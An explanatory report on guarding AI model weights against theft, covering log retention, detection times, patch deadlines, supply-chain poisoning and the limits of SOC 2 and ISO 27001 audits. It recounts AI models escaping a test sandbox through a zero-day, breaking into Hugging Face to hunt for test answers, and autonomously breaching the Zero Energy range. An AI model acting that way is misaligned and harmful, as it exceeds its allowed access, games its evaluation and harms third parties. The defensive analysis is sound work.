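Companies often delete logs too soon. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases by the British security company Sophos, found that problems with how long victims kept their logs had doubled in a year. Many of their firewalls kept records for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. Even 90 days, a common policy, can be too short. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intrusions with the BRICKSTORM malware that went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, by which time a 90-day log held nothing about how the attackers got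 in. Mainly spies use that malware, but a developer can keep records of access to its weights for much longer than 90 days without using much storage. At one kilobyte per entry, a million entries a day add up to 365 GB in a year, less than one copy of a 500 GB model.

### A theft can finish before anyone looks

A log helps stop a theft only if a person or program reacts to it in time. Microsoft's scan of its public code for exposed secrets found the link to 38 TB of data. But Microsoft says the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm, so the link stayed online until an outside company reported it.

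The time to react to a theft of weights depends on the speed of the connection. A 500 GB model contains 4 trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit per second takes 4,000 seconds, or the 67 minutes already mentioned. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes less than seven minutes. A 2 TB model takes four times as long, but RAND warns that a thief may copy only 4 bits of each weight and still have a model that works well.

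These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection and that the receiving computer can keep up. A thief with an account at the same cloud provider may be able to copy the files directly to that account. The data would then bypass the developer's office network, so a firewall there would not record the transfer.

Intruders usually go unnoticed for far longer than a copy takes, according to three security companies' figures for 2025.

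| Source | Cases | From entry to data theft | From entry to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 major incidents | Median two days; 72 minutes or less in the fastest quarter | No comparable figure |
| Sophos | 661 cases, from November 2024 to October 2025 | About 79 hours | Median three days |
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Mandiant's investigations | No comparable figure | Median 14 days |

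The medians differ partly because the companies have different customers. Most of Sophos's cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, many of which already paid Sophos to monitor their systems. Mandiant's cases included spies and North Korean workers hired under false identities. Each group went undetected for a median of 122 days. None of the figures is specific to AI developers, but three days is enough to copy a 500 GB model about 64 times at one gigabit per second.

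That comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because an intruder spends much of the time searching for the weights. The time from theft to detection is more relevant, and Sophos also found that victims detected the attack 1.87 hours after the data left. If that period began with the first byte, a thief copying at one gigabit per second would have finished about 45 minutes before detection. Weight theft might take longer to detect, since ransomware locks the victim's files and a quiet copy gives no such obvious sign. Sophos also found that 79% of data thefts happened outside working hours.

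Scattered records slow defenders further. In 87% of its cases, Palo Alto Networks needed evidence from at least two sources to work out what had happened, and in some it needed ten. A responder who has to compare logs from the weight store, the identity provider and the network will not finish within seven minutes.

A 24-hour on-call team is too slow by itself when weights can be copied at 10 gigabits per second. SL2 doesn't require an automatic response, and only higher levels require output limits and approval by several people. But a developer can use ordinary cloud tools to set a simple rule that blocks an account and alerts the security team if any account other than those of approved programs reads more than 10 GB of weights. At 10 gigabits per second, reading 10 GB takes eight seconds, and that is 2% of a 500 GB model. A researcher with a good reason to read more will occasionally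 set off the alarm and lose some time.

A thief who had taken over the loading program would not trigger the rule, because that program reads the whole model every time it starts. The company therefore has to watch where the data goes after the program reads it. The public service sends out text, so a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes from its servers to an unknown address is reason enough to cut the connection.

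## Can patching keep up with criminals who use AI?

Access rules, encryption and logs all depend on software, and a flaw in that software can let an attacker past them without a password. A patch is an update that repairs such a flaw. Under the two baseline levels, a company has between one week and one month to install most patches. That was usually quick enough in 2018, but by 2025 attackers were exploiting flaws, on average, a week before the patch came out. In 2026, AI tools sharply increased the number of flaws that companies have to fix.

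### Why publishing a patch starts a race

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its maker didn't intend, such as run an attacker's commands. The maker fixes it by publishing a corrected version, but each old copy keeps the flaw until its owner installs the new version.

Publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw is. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, then try to write a working attack before companies finish updating. For open-source software, anyone can read the change directly, sometimes before the new version is out. AI tools help attackers because comparing two pieces of code is a routine task for language models.

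A patch also makes the flaw cheaper to attack. RAND puts the market price of a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, so even the cheapest would use up the whole budget of an OC2 operation. Once a flaw is public, attacks on it are added to ready-made toolkits that even people with very limited expertise can use to probe a company's systems. A company that doesn't update therefore faces many more attackers after the patch than before it.

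Sometimes the first patch doesn't fully work. RAND cites a flaw in Microsoft's software that the company took months to fix properly, while attackers exploited it on a large scale. A deadline for installing patches that starts when the patch comes out gives no protection during those months.

### The deadlines at each level

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff devices | Two weeks | 7 days | 2 days |
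| Production systems, such as the public AI service | Up to a month if updating is difficult or risky | 21 days | 7 days |
| Updates with a deadline | All | Security updates | Critical security updates |
| Penalty for a late device | None | It loses access | It loses access |

RAND gives the SL2 and SL3 figures as examples, not fixed rules. Both levels also cover firmware and microcode, the software built into devices and processors.

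Production systems get more time for patching because the company first tests that an update won't take the service down. Installing a patch also interrupts an AI training run, which can last for months, because the machines have to restart. If the developer saves checkpoints often, it can resume from the latest one and lose hours of work at most.

The 21-day deadline at SL2 is an outer limit. SL2 also requires the security team to follow news of new flaws, fix the most urgent ones promptly and search the company's own systems for others. A team that left a dangerous flaw open for three weeks because the deadline allowed it would not meet SL2.

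### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Google's analysts measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this time fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch was released, so in 2025 even a company that installed patches immediately would, on average, have done so about a week after the first known attack.

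However, individual flaws vary widely around the average. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, half of them 24 days before the patch and half 10 days after it. The average is −7 days, yet a company that installs every patch within a week avoids half of the attacks. The average also excludes flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority.

Known attacks show what the deadlines can and can't do.

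| Attack | When attackers used the flaw | Deadlines that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| SamSam ransomware, 2015–2018 | At least three years after the flaws became known | All |
| LastPass | More than two years after the patch | All, if they had covered the employee's own computer |
| Fortinet VPN devices | Within days of a patch | SL3's, perhaps |
| Microsoft SharePoint, 2025 | At least two groups before the patch, three more after it | None against the early groups; the shorter ones, perhaps, against the later groups |
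| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Before the patch, from August or earlier | None |

According to RAND, SamSam had earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018 from victims who had left flaws unpatched for years. Meeting the SL1 patching deadlines would have stopped it. The deadlines work against the attackers SL1 is meant for, who run downloaded tools against any system they can reach.

The Oracle thefts are more worrying for an AI developer, because the attackers were probably extortionists. They used a zero-day in business software, and wrote to the victims in September 2025 saying they had stolen documents. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days in internet-facing business software.

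This points to a weakness in the SL2 deadlines. Production systems get 21 days, three times as long as laptops, but they include the machines that anyone on the internet can reach directly. A developer can fix this by setting a much shorter deadline for internet-facing systems and keeping the 21 days for machines deep inside its network.

Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. Groups that specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group. Kutscher puts the median time for this handover at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. So after patching a flaw that attackers already knew about, a company has to search its logs for signs that someone exploited it.

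### Slow patching or better attackers?

In Verizon's annual breach report, exploited flaws have overtaken stolen logins as the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years of reports. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the report's incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the most capable AI models of 2026 existed. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of break-ins, has ranked exploited flaws first for six years in a row.

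CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to AI. The report's figures, which the Center for Internet Security (CIS) summarises in *Security Stagflation*, support this view. Organisations took an average of 43 days to repair a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, while the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws. The average organisation therefore missed even the one-month limit that SL1 allows for difficult cases. A developer that meets the SL2 deadlines is much faster, and an opportunist who scans thousands of companies will find easier victims elsewhere.

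Attackers were also improving. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Exploited flaws also reached CISA's catalogue sooner after publication than in 2024.

### Over 100,000 flaws in 2026

The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. It attributes most of the increase to AI, according to the French technology site Clubic. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, received over a thousand fixes in a month, according to the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months,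 warns cyber chief* (2026).

VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, much the same share as before. Since the number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has too, reaching roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. But British officials said in early November that they had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discoveries. The two statements can both be true if attackers are using a wider range of flaws without breaking into many more companies.

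### Choosing what to patch first

Suppose 5% of the year's flaws affect software that an AI developer uses. That makes 5,000 flaws by mid-November, or about 16 a day. Attackers exploit perhaps 70 of the 5,000. If the security team can handle ten a day and takes them in order of arrival, a flaw reported at the end of the first month waits about 17 days, and one reported a week later waits longer than the 21-day limit. The team would spend almost all its time on flaws that nobody attacks while the dangerous ones waited in the queue.

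The patching workload grows more slowly than this, because one update can fix hundreds of flaws. But each update still needs testing, and some need a restart.

Choosing which flaws to patch by severity score still leaves too many. According to RAND, almost 30,000 flaws scored 9 or higher out of 10 in the decade to mid-2023, or about eight a day. For comparison, one public database lists 186 flaws discovered in 2022 that attackers used, and rates only 47 of them as highly valuable to attackers.

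It is more useful to ask whether anyone is exploiting the flaw already, whether an outsider can reach it, and how close it would bring an intruder to the weights. A developer might rank four flaws like this:

| Flaw in | Known attacks? | Who can reach it? | What it leads to | Reasonable deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The VPN gateway | Yes | Anyone on the internet | The internal network | Hours |
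| The program that runs the public model | No | Any user | Decrypted weights in memory | One or two days |
| Researchers' browsers | Yes | Any website they visit | Their open sessions | Two days, as at SL3 |
| An internal billing tool | No | Employees | Payment records | 21 days, as at SL2 |

The flaw in the model program comes second even though nobody has attacked it yet. CISA's catalogue can list a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack, so a company that patches only the listed flaws will sometimes be among the first victims. AI may also make it easy to write attacks on flaws that criminals used to ignore, which would increase the share they exploit.

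If a dangerous flaw has no patch yet, the developer can switch off the affected feature, block outside access to the machine or take it offline. The developer needs to decide in advance who may do this, because the person on call may otherwise hesitate to shut down a service that earns millions of dollars a day.

### The Zero Energy test

Patching defends against people who know how to attack software, and AI may be giving that ability to people who never had it. The best measurement so far comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

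AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended security practices, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path that its designers knew of. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

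| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For the first time on its ranges, AISI also saw the models form theories about the network, test them, and build or repair their own tools.

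The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that there was also no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders probably matters most, because in 15 hours an intruder does many things that could set off an alarm, and a team on call could shut the intruder out. Because of the head start, the result is weaker evidence about breaking into a network from outside than about moving through it afterwards.

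Tests on real products gave more modest results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular asked models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Finding a good zero-day in well-defended software still seems to be beyond a hobbyist with a chatbot.

### Does AI move criminals into a higher class?

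At $168 a run, an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could pay for five attempts on a network like Zero Energy. In its attacker classes, RAND assumes that people with so little money also have little skill, but that assumption fails if they can hire a skilled attacker by the hour.

But criminals first need a model that will do the work, and hosted models usually refuse. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still matters because a criminal can keep trying until a jailbreak works, though OpenAI can close the account when it notices.

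Open-weight models don't have this drawback for criminals, since nobody supervises their use. Their cyber abilities are about four months behind those of the best closed models, according to the technology site The Decoder, compared with six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. If a four-month gap held, criminals could download something like GPT-6.2 Astra around March 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps of 2026, so a comparable open model could take longer to arrive. Criminals could also steal a closed model's weights and train away its refusals, which gives AI developers one more reason to protect those weights.

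Criminals' use of AI has so far been less impressive than the test results. Mandiant found that attackers in 2025 used AI to speed up their work, and one piece of malware used AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for credentials. But Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

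The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use software written for security testers that lets AI agents carry out an attack. They connect it to cheap open models, or to hosted models through illegal resellers, so the trade in hijacked model access supplies other criminals with tools for breaking in. One such attack reportedly hit the European Commission. But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

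So far, AI mainly lets criminals do more of what they could already do, faster and more cheaply. In RAND's terms, that makes an OC1 amateur more like an OC2 professional, who has weeks to spend and knows the standard methods. It also increases the number of attempts, which raises the chance that one succeeds. Moving from OC2 to OC3 is harder, because an OC3 syndicate also has months to spend and people who can deceive or recruit employees. For attacks on software alone, though, an unrestricted model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra could take an opportunist much of the way to OC3.

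This would also change what the security levels should contain, because RAND assigned defences to each level based on what each class of attacker could do. If AI lets amateurs use an attack route that used to need a professional, the defence against it belongs in SL1 instead of SL2. The published lists still reflect what attackers could do in 2024.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The company announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had run the intrusion from beginning to end. The agent system got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it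 hosts.

Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the break-in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a set of hacking problems, with reduced refusals. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a zero-day in a program that supplied software packages and used it to get out. They then used stolen credentials and further zero-days to break into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

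No criminal took part, so the case is not evidence of what criminals can do today. It does counter the objection that simulated networks in tests like Zero Energy are too easy, because the models got through at two companies with real security teams. No patch deadline would have stopped the zero-days, since no patches existed. Giving credentials short lifetimes and narrow permissions does limit what an intruder can do with stolen ones.

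Other cases that summer depended more on basic mistakes. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and most of them got in by simple means such as exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Baseline controls are the right defence against such methods.

### Defenders have the same tools

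Hugging Face also used AI to catch the intruder. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of several alerts revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. An AI attacker that tries thousands of things leaves many traces, which helps a defender who has good logs and software fast enough to read them.

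Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but they refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. An AI developer has an advantage because it can give its security team a less restricted version of its own model, provided it guards that version as carefully as the weights themselves.

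AI also finds flaws before criminals do, so the record number of patches in 2026 is partly a sign of success. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer keep it as a zero-day. If this continues, well-maintained software could become safer than it was before AI.

Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, is less hopeful. He argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, building on the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker's agent can try something at once, and the attacker loses little if it crashes the victim's server. If a defender's agent crashes the same server, it causes the outage it was supposed to prevent, so people want to approve its changes first.

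AI can find a flaw and draft a repair in minutes, but the software's maker has to check and release the repair, and then thousands of companies have to test and install it. These later steps haven't sped up nearly as much. CIS describes a backlog of flaw reports so large that some reporting programmes have closed, including the one for cURL, a data-transfer tool that many programs use. The bug bounty that SL2 requires can develop the same kind of backlog.

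For the next year or two, Chismon's argument seems stronger, at least for companies with a lot of old software. AI developers are better placed to keep up than most companies, because they have the best models, skilled engineers and fairly new systems. They can let AI install and test patches automatically where a failure would do little harm, and keep human approval for other systems.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That patching deadline is far stricter than SL2's, and stricter than SL3's seven days for production systems. Few companies could meet it for everything they run, but it is realistic for a handful of internet-facing machines. Exposing fewer systems is therefore an important part of the advice, because a machine that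 outsiders can't reach can usually wait a few days for a patch.

### When the update is the attack

Updating quickly can also introduce malware. Modern programs include hundreds of packages, which are pieces of code that other people write and publish in public registries. A criminal who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish a new release containing malware. Companies that update automatically then install it, often on the build systems and laptops that hold machine credentials. The TanStack worm spread through malicious releases in this way.

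Some teams therefore wait a few days before installing an ordinary update, so that others have time to discover if it is poisoned. They install updates faster only when those updates fix a security flaw. Two cases that RAND cites show how much the length of the wait matters.

In December 2022 an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, software that many developers use to train AI models. People who installed PyTorch's daily test version over the next five days also got the malware. Waiting seven days before installing new versions would have protected them. In early 2024 someone hid a back door in xz, a compression tool found on many Linux systems. An engineer discovered it 34 days after the first release that contained it, so waiting a week would not have helped.

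The waiting period largely fits the baseline deadlines. SL2 sets example deadlines only for security updates, so a company can hold back other updates for a week. SL1's deadline covers all updates, but a company that waits a week still has another week to install them. The conflict is sharper at SL3, where a critical fix for a laptop must be installed within two days, which leaves little time to see whether anyone else has trouble with it.

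Deciding which updates are urgent is the hard part. Package maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid alerting attackers, and a company that waits to install the update stays exposed without knowing it. A criminal can also label a poisoned release as an urgent security fix. Before skipping the wait, someone should check that an independent source, such as a public vulnerability database, describes the same flaw, and that the company uses the part of the package that has it. An AI tool can read through the changes for anything suspicious in a few minutes, so this check takes less work than it used to.

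Waiting also depends on other people finding the malware. If every company waited a week, nobody would be infected on the first day, so nobody would notice anything odd on their own systems, and discovery would be left to the security companies and researchers who scan new releases. They catch many poisoned packages quickly, so waiting is still useful, though less so against a patient attacker who hides the malware well.

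How soon to install an update also depends on who publishes it. Browsers and operating systems come from a few large companies with tight control over what they release, and criminals constantly attack flaws in them, so it makes sense to update them at once. A small package maintained by one volunteer carries more risk of a poisoned release and usually attracts fewer attacks on its flaws, so its updates can wait. Large suppliers have also shipped poisoned updates, as the software company SolarWinds did in 2020, but such cases are rare.

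A company can enforce the wait with a package cache, an internal server that fetches packages from the public registries and passes on only those that are old enough. Build systems then get their packages from the cache and need no internet connection. OpenAI's models escaped in July through a cache of this kind, so the cache belongs among the systems that a developer patches first.

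## What do SOC 2, ISO 27001 and security laws show about a developer?

An outsider can't see how quickly an AI developer installs patches or how many of its staff can open the weights, so business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the company's security controls. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that the company manages its security according to an international standard. Both deal with many of the same subjects as SL1 and SL2, but the developer chooses which of its systems they cover and may leave out the ones where it trains its models. Laws in the EU and California now require the largest developers to protect their weights, or at least to publish how they do it.

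### How a SOC 2 report works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, and only a licensed accounting firm can issue a report. An examination goes as follows:

1. The company chooses the system it wants examined and writes a description of it.
2. It lists its controls, for instance that staff need a second factor to log in, or that it closes accounts within a day of someone leaving.
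3. Its managers sign a statement that the description is fair and that the controls meet the criteria.
4. The auditor tests the controls and writes an opinion.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add other subjects such as confidentiality or privacy. The SOC 2 criteria call for controls that restrict access to protected information but don't specify a method, so a login code sent by text message and a hardware key can both be acceptable.

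For a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed and in place on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is much better evidence, because almost any company can get its controls in order for a single day.

Even then, the auditor usually checks only a sample. Suppose 200 people left a developer last year and four of their accounts stayed open. A thief needs only one of them. If the auditor picks 25 of the 200 at random, there is a 58% chance that the sample includes none of the four, so a control that works 98% of the time can pass the audit without a remark.

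If the auditor finds a failure, the report lists it as an exception. Serious failures lead to a qualified opinion, which means the company didn't meet some of the criteria. SOC 2 has no score or certificate, so a company that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is saying only that it has a report.

The auditor also judges the controls by whether the company keeps its commitments to customers, who mostly care about their own data and whether the service stays up. A developer could keep all these commitments and still guard its weights badly, because the weights belong to the developer and a thief can copy them without touching customer records.

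### How ISO 27001 certification works

ISO 27001 is a standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks through which a company handles security risks. Under the current edition, from 2022, a company prepares for certification in five steps:

1. It decides which offices, teams and systems the management system covers.
2. It assesses the risks to the information there, and decides how much risk it will accept.
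3. It chooses controls to reduce the other risks and compares them with the standard's list of 93.
4. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls it needs, whether they are in place, and why it left out any of the 93.
5. It audits itself, and its managers review the results.

An outside certification body then audits the company, first checking the documents and then checking whether people follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year and a full one before renewal.

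ISO 27001 suits weights better than SOC 2 in one respect, because its risk assessment covers the company's own information as well as its customers'. Several of its 93 controls are also relevant to weight theft, including an inventory of assets, secure login, logging, and measures against data leaks. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could list checkpoint theft as a risk, judge it unlikely and do nothing more about it. The auditor mainly checks that the company assessed its risks consistently and did what it decided to do.

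### A developer that holds both

Suppose lab.example has a clean SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. It sells access to its model through a public service, and it trains new models on a separate research cluster. A customer who reads the documents closely would find these passages:

| Where to look | Wording in this example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, description of the system | "The public AI service, its customer database and supporting servers" | The research cluster is out of scope |
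| SOC 2, outside providers | The report excludes controls run by the cloud company | The reader also needs the cloud company's own report |
| SOC 2, tests and results | The auditor sampled accounts "with access to production" | Nobody tested researchers' accounts on the cluster |
| ISO 27001 certificate, scope | "Operation and support of the public AI service" | Training and research are out of scope |
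| ISO 27001, Statement of Applicability | Data leak prevention applies, "through email filtering" | The control exists but wouldn't stop a 500 GB transfer |

The SOC 2 report and the ISO 27001 certificate cover the finished model on the public service, but not the 90 checkpoints from the last training run. Both documents are accurate, and they are useful to a customer who wants to know whether its own data is safe. For judging whether the weights are safe, they are less useful because they cover only one copy out of many.

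The audits may still give indirect evidence about the cluster. If researchers log in to it through the same identity provider as everyone else, the auditor has tested part of their login too. The audits give no evidence about a cluster that has its own administrator accounts.

Even if the developer put the cluster in scope, neither document would normally answer these questions about the weights:

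- How many complete copies exist, including checkpoints and backups?
- How many people and programs can read one?
- Does opening the weights require a fresh touch of a hardware key?
- How much data can leave before someone or something stops the transfer?

Most outsiders can't check the scope of a SOC 2 report, because companies usually share the reports only with customers, under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can more easily get a copy of an ISO 27001 certificate, which states the scope, but the Statement of Applicability is often confidential too.

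OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate on their trust pages, where companies publish security information for customers. Google has both for its cloud services. OpenAI describes its SOC 2 report as covering its developer service and the business versions of ChatGPT. That scope makes sense for a customer document, but it leaves unclear whether an auditor has ever tested the systems where OpenAI trains its models. Anthropic also has a certificate for ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI responsibly that isn't mainly about theft.

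### How far they match SL1 and SL2

RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2 don't mention SOC 2 or ISO 27001. SL2 requires developers to follow a NIST framework for writing secure software, but a general security standard first appears at SL3, with the NIST rules for companies that handle sensitive US government information. Only the controls behind a certificate therefore count towards SL2, not the certificate itself.

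| Subject | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | SL1 | SL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Limited by job and reviewed regularly | A few predefined roles | Tracked, with unneeded rights removed often |
| Login | The company chooses the method, usually some form of MFA | MFA, including text codes | Hardware keys for the weights |
| Patches | The company sets its own deadlines | Two weeks to a month | 7 days for staff devices, 21 for production |
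| Logs | The company decides which events to record | Who opened the weights, and when | Every sensitive action, in a log nobody can edit |
| Outside testing | An audit; a penetration test is common but optional | None | An accredited outside review with a penetration test |
| Copies of the weights | No specific rule | No specific rule | Prevented, or searched for regularly |

A developer with a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, both wide in scope, probably meets most of SL1. The audits also cover many of SL2's administrative measures, such as staff training, supplier reviews and plans for handling a breach, but they don't require the stricter parts of SL2.

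An auditor compares a company's patching record with the company's own policy. A developer passes if it promises to fix serious flaws within 90 days and takes 80. If another promises seven days and takes ten, its report may contain an exception, even though it is eight times as fast. A company that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to set long deadlines. Customers who want to know how quickly a company patches should ask for its deadline and actual times instead of relying on the auditor's opinion.

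### Do audits make a company safer?

The first argument for these standards and laws is that they push companies to keep up with routine security work. Security teams often know they should close old accounts and review access rights every quarter, but they put it off when they are busy. A company that expects an auditor to ask for proof has to assign each task to someone and keep records. At a young AI company that has grown from 50 people to 500 in a year, the first audit may be the first time anyone has written down who has access to what.

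Customers also push developers to spend on security. According to Inc., compliance with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can decide whether a company wins a contract with a large enterprise or a government. A security chief may well get funding when a sale depends on it, even if the company wouldn't provide it just to prevent theft.

If a buyer only wants to see that a document exists, the seller's cheapest response is a narrow scope, undemanding controls and a lenient auditor. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and most of its customers never read past the first page. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a "checkbox exercise".

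Clean audits also haven't prevented some well-known breaches. Okta had both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate when an intruder stole session tokens from its support system in 2023. Snowflake had both when criminals took its customers' data in 2024. The audits may well have been right about Snowflake itself, since the weakness was in the customers' accounts. A SOC 2 report usually lists the controls that customers must supply themselves, such as requiring MFA on their accounts. A developer that stores weights with an audited cloud provider should read that list first, because the provider's auditor didn't test those controls.

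Two breaches don't show that audits are useless, since nobody counts the breaches that audits prevented. There is little good evidence comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret. Certified companies tend to be larger and hold more valuable data, so they attract more attacks. They also keep better logs, so they discover more of their breaches. A study could easily find more recorded breaches among certified companies even if certification helped prevent them.

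The closest figure is for Cyber Essentials, the British government's certificate for basic security. The government says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful companies are more likely to sign up, so the certificate can't be the cause of the whole difference. Cyber Essentials is also more specific than SOC 2 or ISO 27001, because it prescribes five groups of technical controls, including a 14-day deadline for serious security updates that companies can't replace with their own. If the figure reflects a real effect, it supports concrete rules like RAND's more than it supports general audits.

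SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are probably worth having to protect model weights from OC1 amateurs and careless mistakes, and a developer with neither deserves suspicion. Having both shows that a developer can run a security programme, but a customer or regulator still has to ask separately how it protects the weights.

### The accusations against Delve

An audit is also only as reliable as the auditor. Delve is an American start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for one of its customers alleged that it supplied invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and sent customers to audit firms that signed without checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

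According to the author, Delve's software offered the customer ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten standard risks and three standard "security incidents", which the customer only had to accept. The author also says that before any work had begun, a public page listed the customer's security measures, including a penetration test and data recovery exercises that the customer never carried out.

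The price was another warning sign. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had been free, $6,000 would have paid the testers only $30 an hour, far less than skilled testers charge.

If the account is true, the audits broke the main rule of SOC 2 auditing, that whoever sets up the controls can't also judge them. An auditor has to design the tests, weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion independently. DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went to the same two audit firms, and that their reports were identical. Some repetition is normal because many small companies use the same cloud services and template policies, but identical test results are much harder to explain innocently.

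Delve denied the accusations. According to TechInformed, the company said that it doesn't conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditors. Four days later, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The evidence comes from an anonymous author with a grievance, though the author also posted leaked reports that others can examine. Oliver had not verified the claims but found them specific enough to take seriously.

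Delve's customers included AI companies. DeepDelver names Lovable, whose product writes software; Bland, which makes AI phone agents; and Cluely, which makes an AI meeting assistant. None is a frontier developer, and such companies mostly build on other companies' models, so they are unlikely to hold weights worth millions. DeepDelver presents most customers as victims. But the author admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

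LiteLLM is more relevant to weights because its open-source software, which connects programs to many different AI models, handles the keys to those models. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that Delve was responsible for LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications. In March 2026, malware that steals credentials got into LiteLLM's software through another program it depended on. Even a thorough audit might not have prevented this, so the malware doesn't prove that the audit was bad. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia, the company's chief executive, announced that it would redo both certifications with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors.

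Companies other than the buyer can end up relying on a false report. Inc., citing one of Delve's founders, puts the company's customers at more than 1,000. Some large technology companies appear to have accepted Delve's documents when they reviewed suppliers, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and at least one public company reportedly cited a Delve report in filings to the US financial regulator. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable for them.

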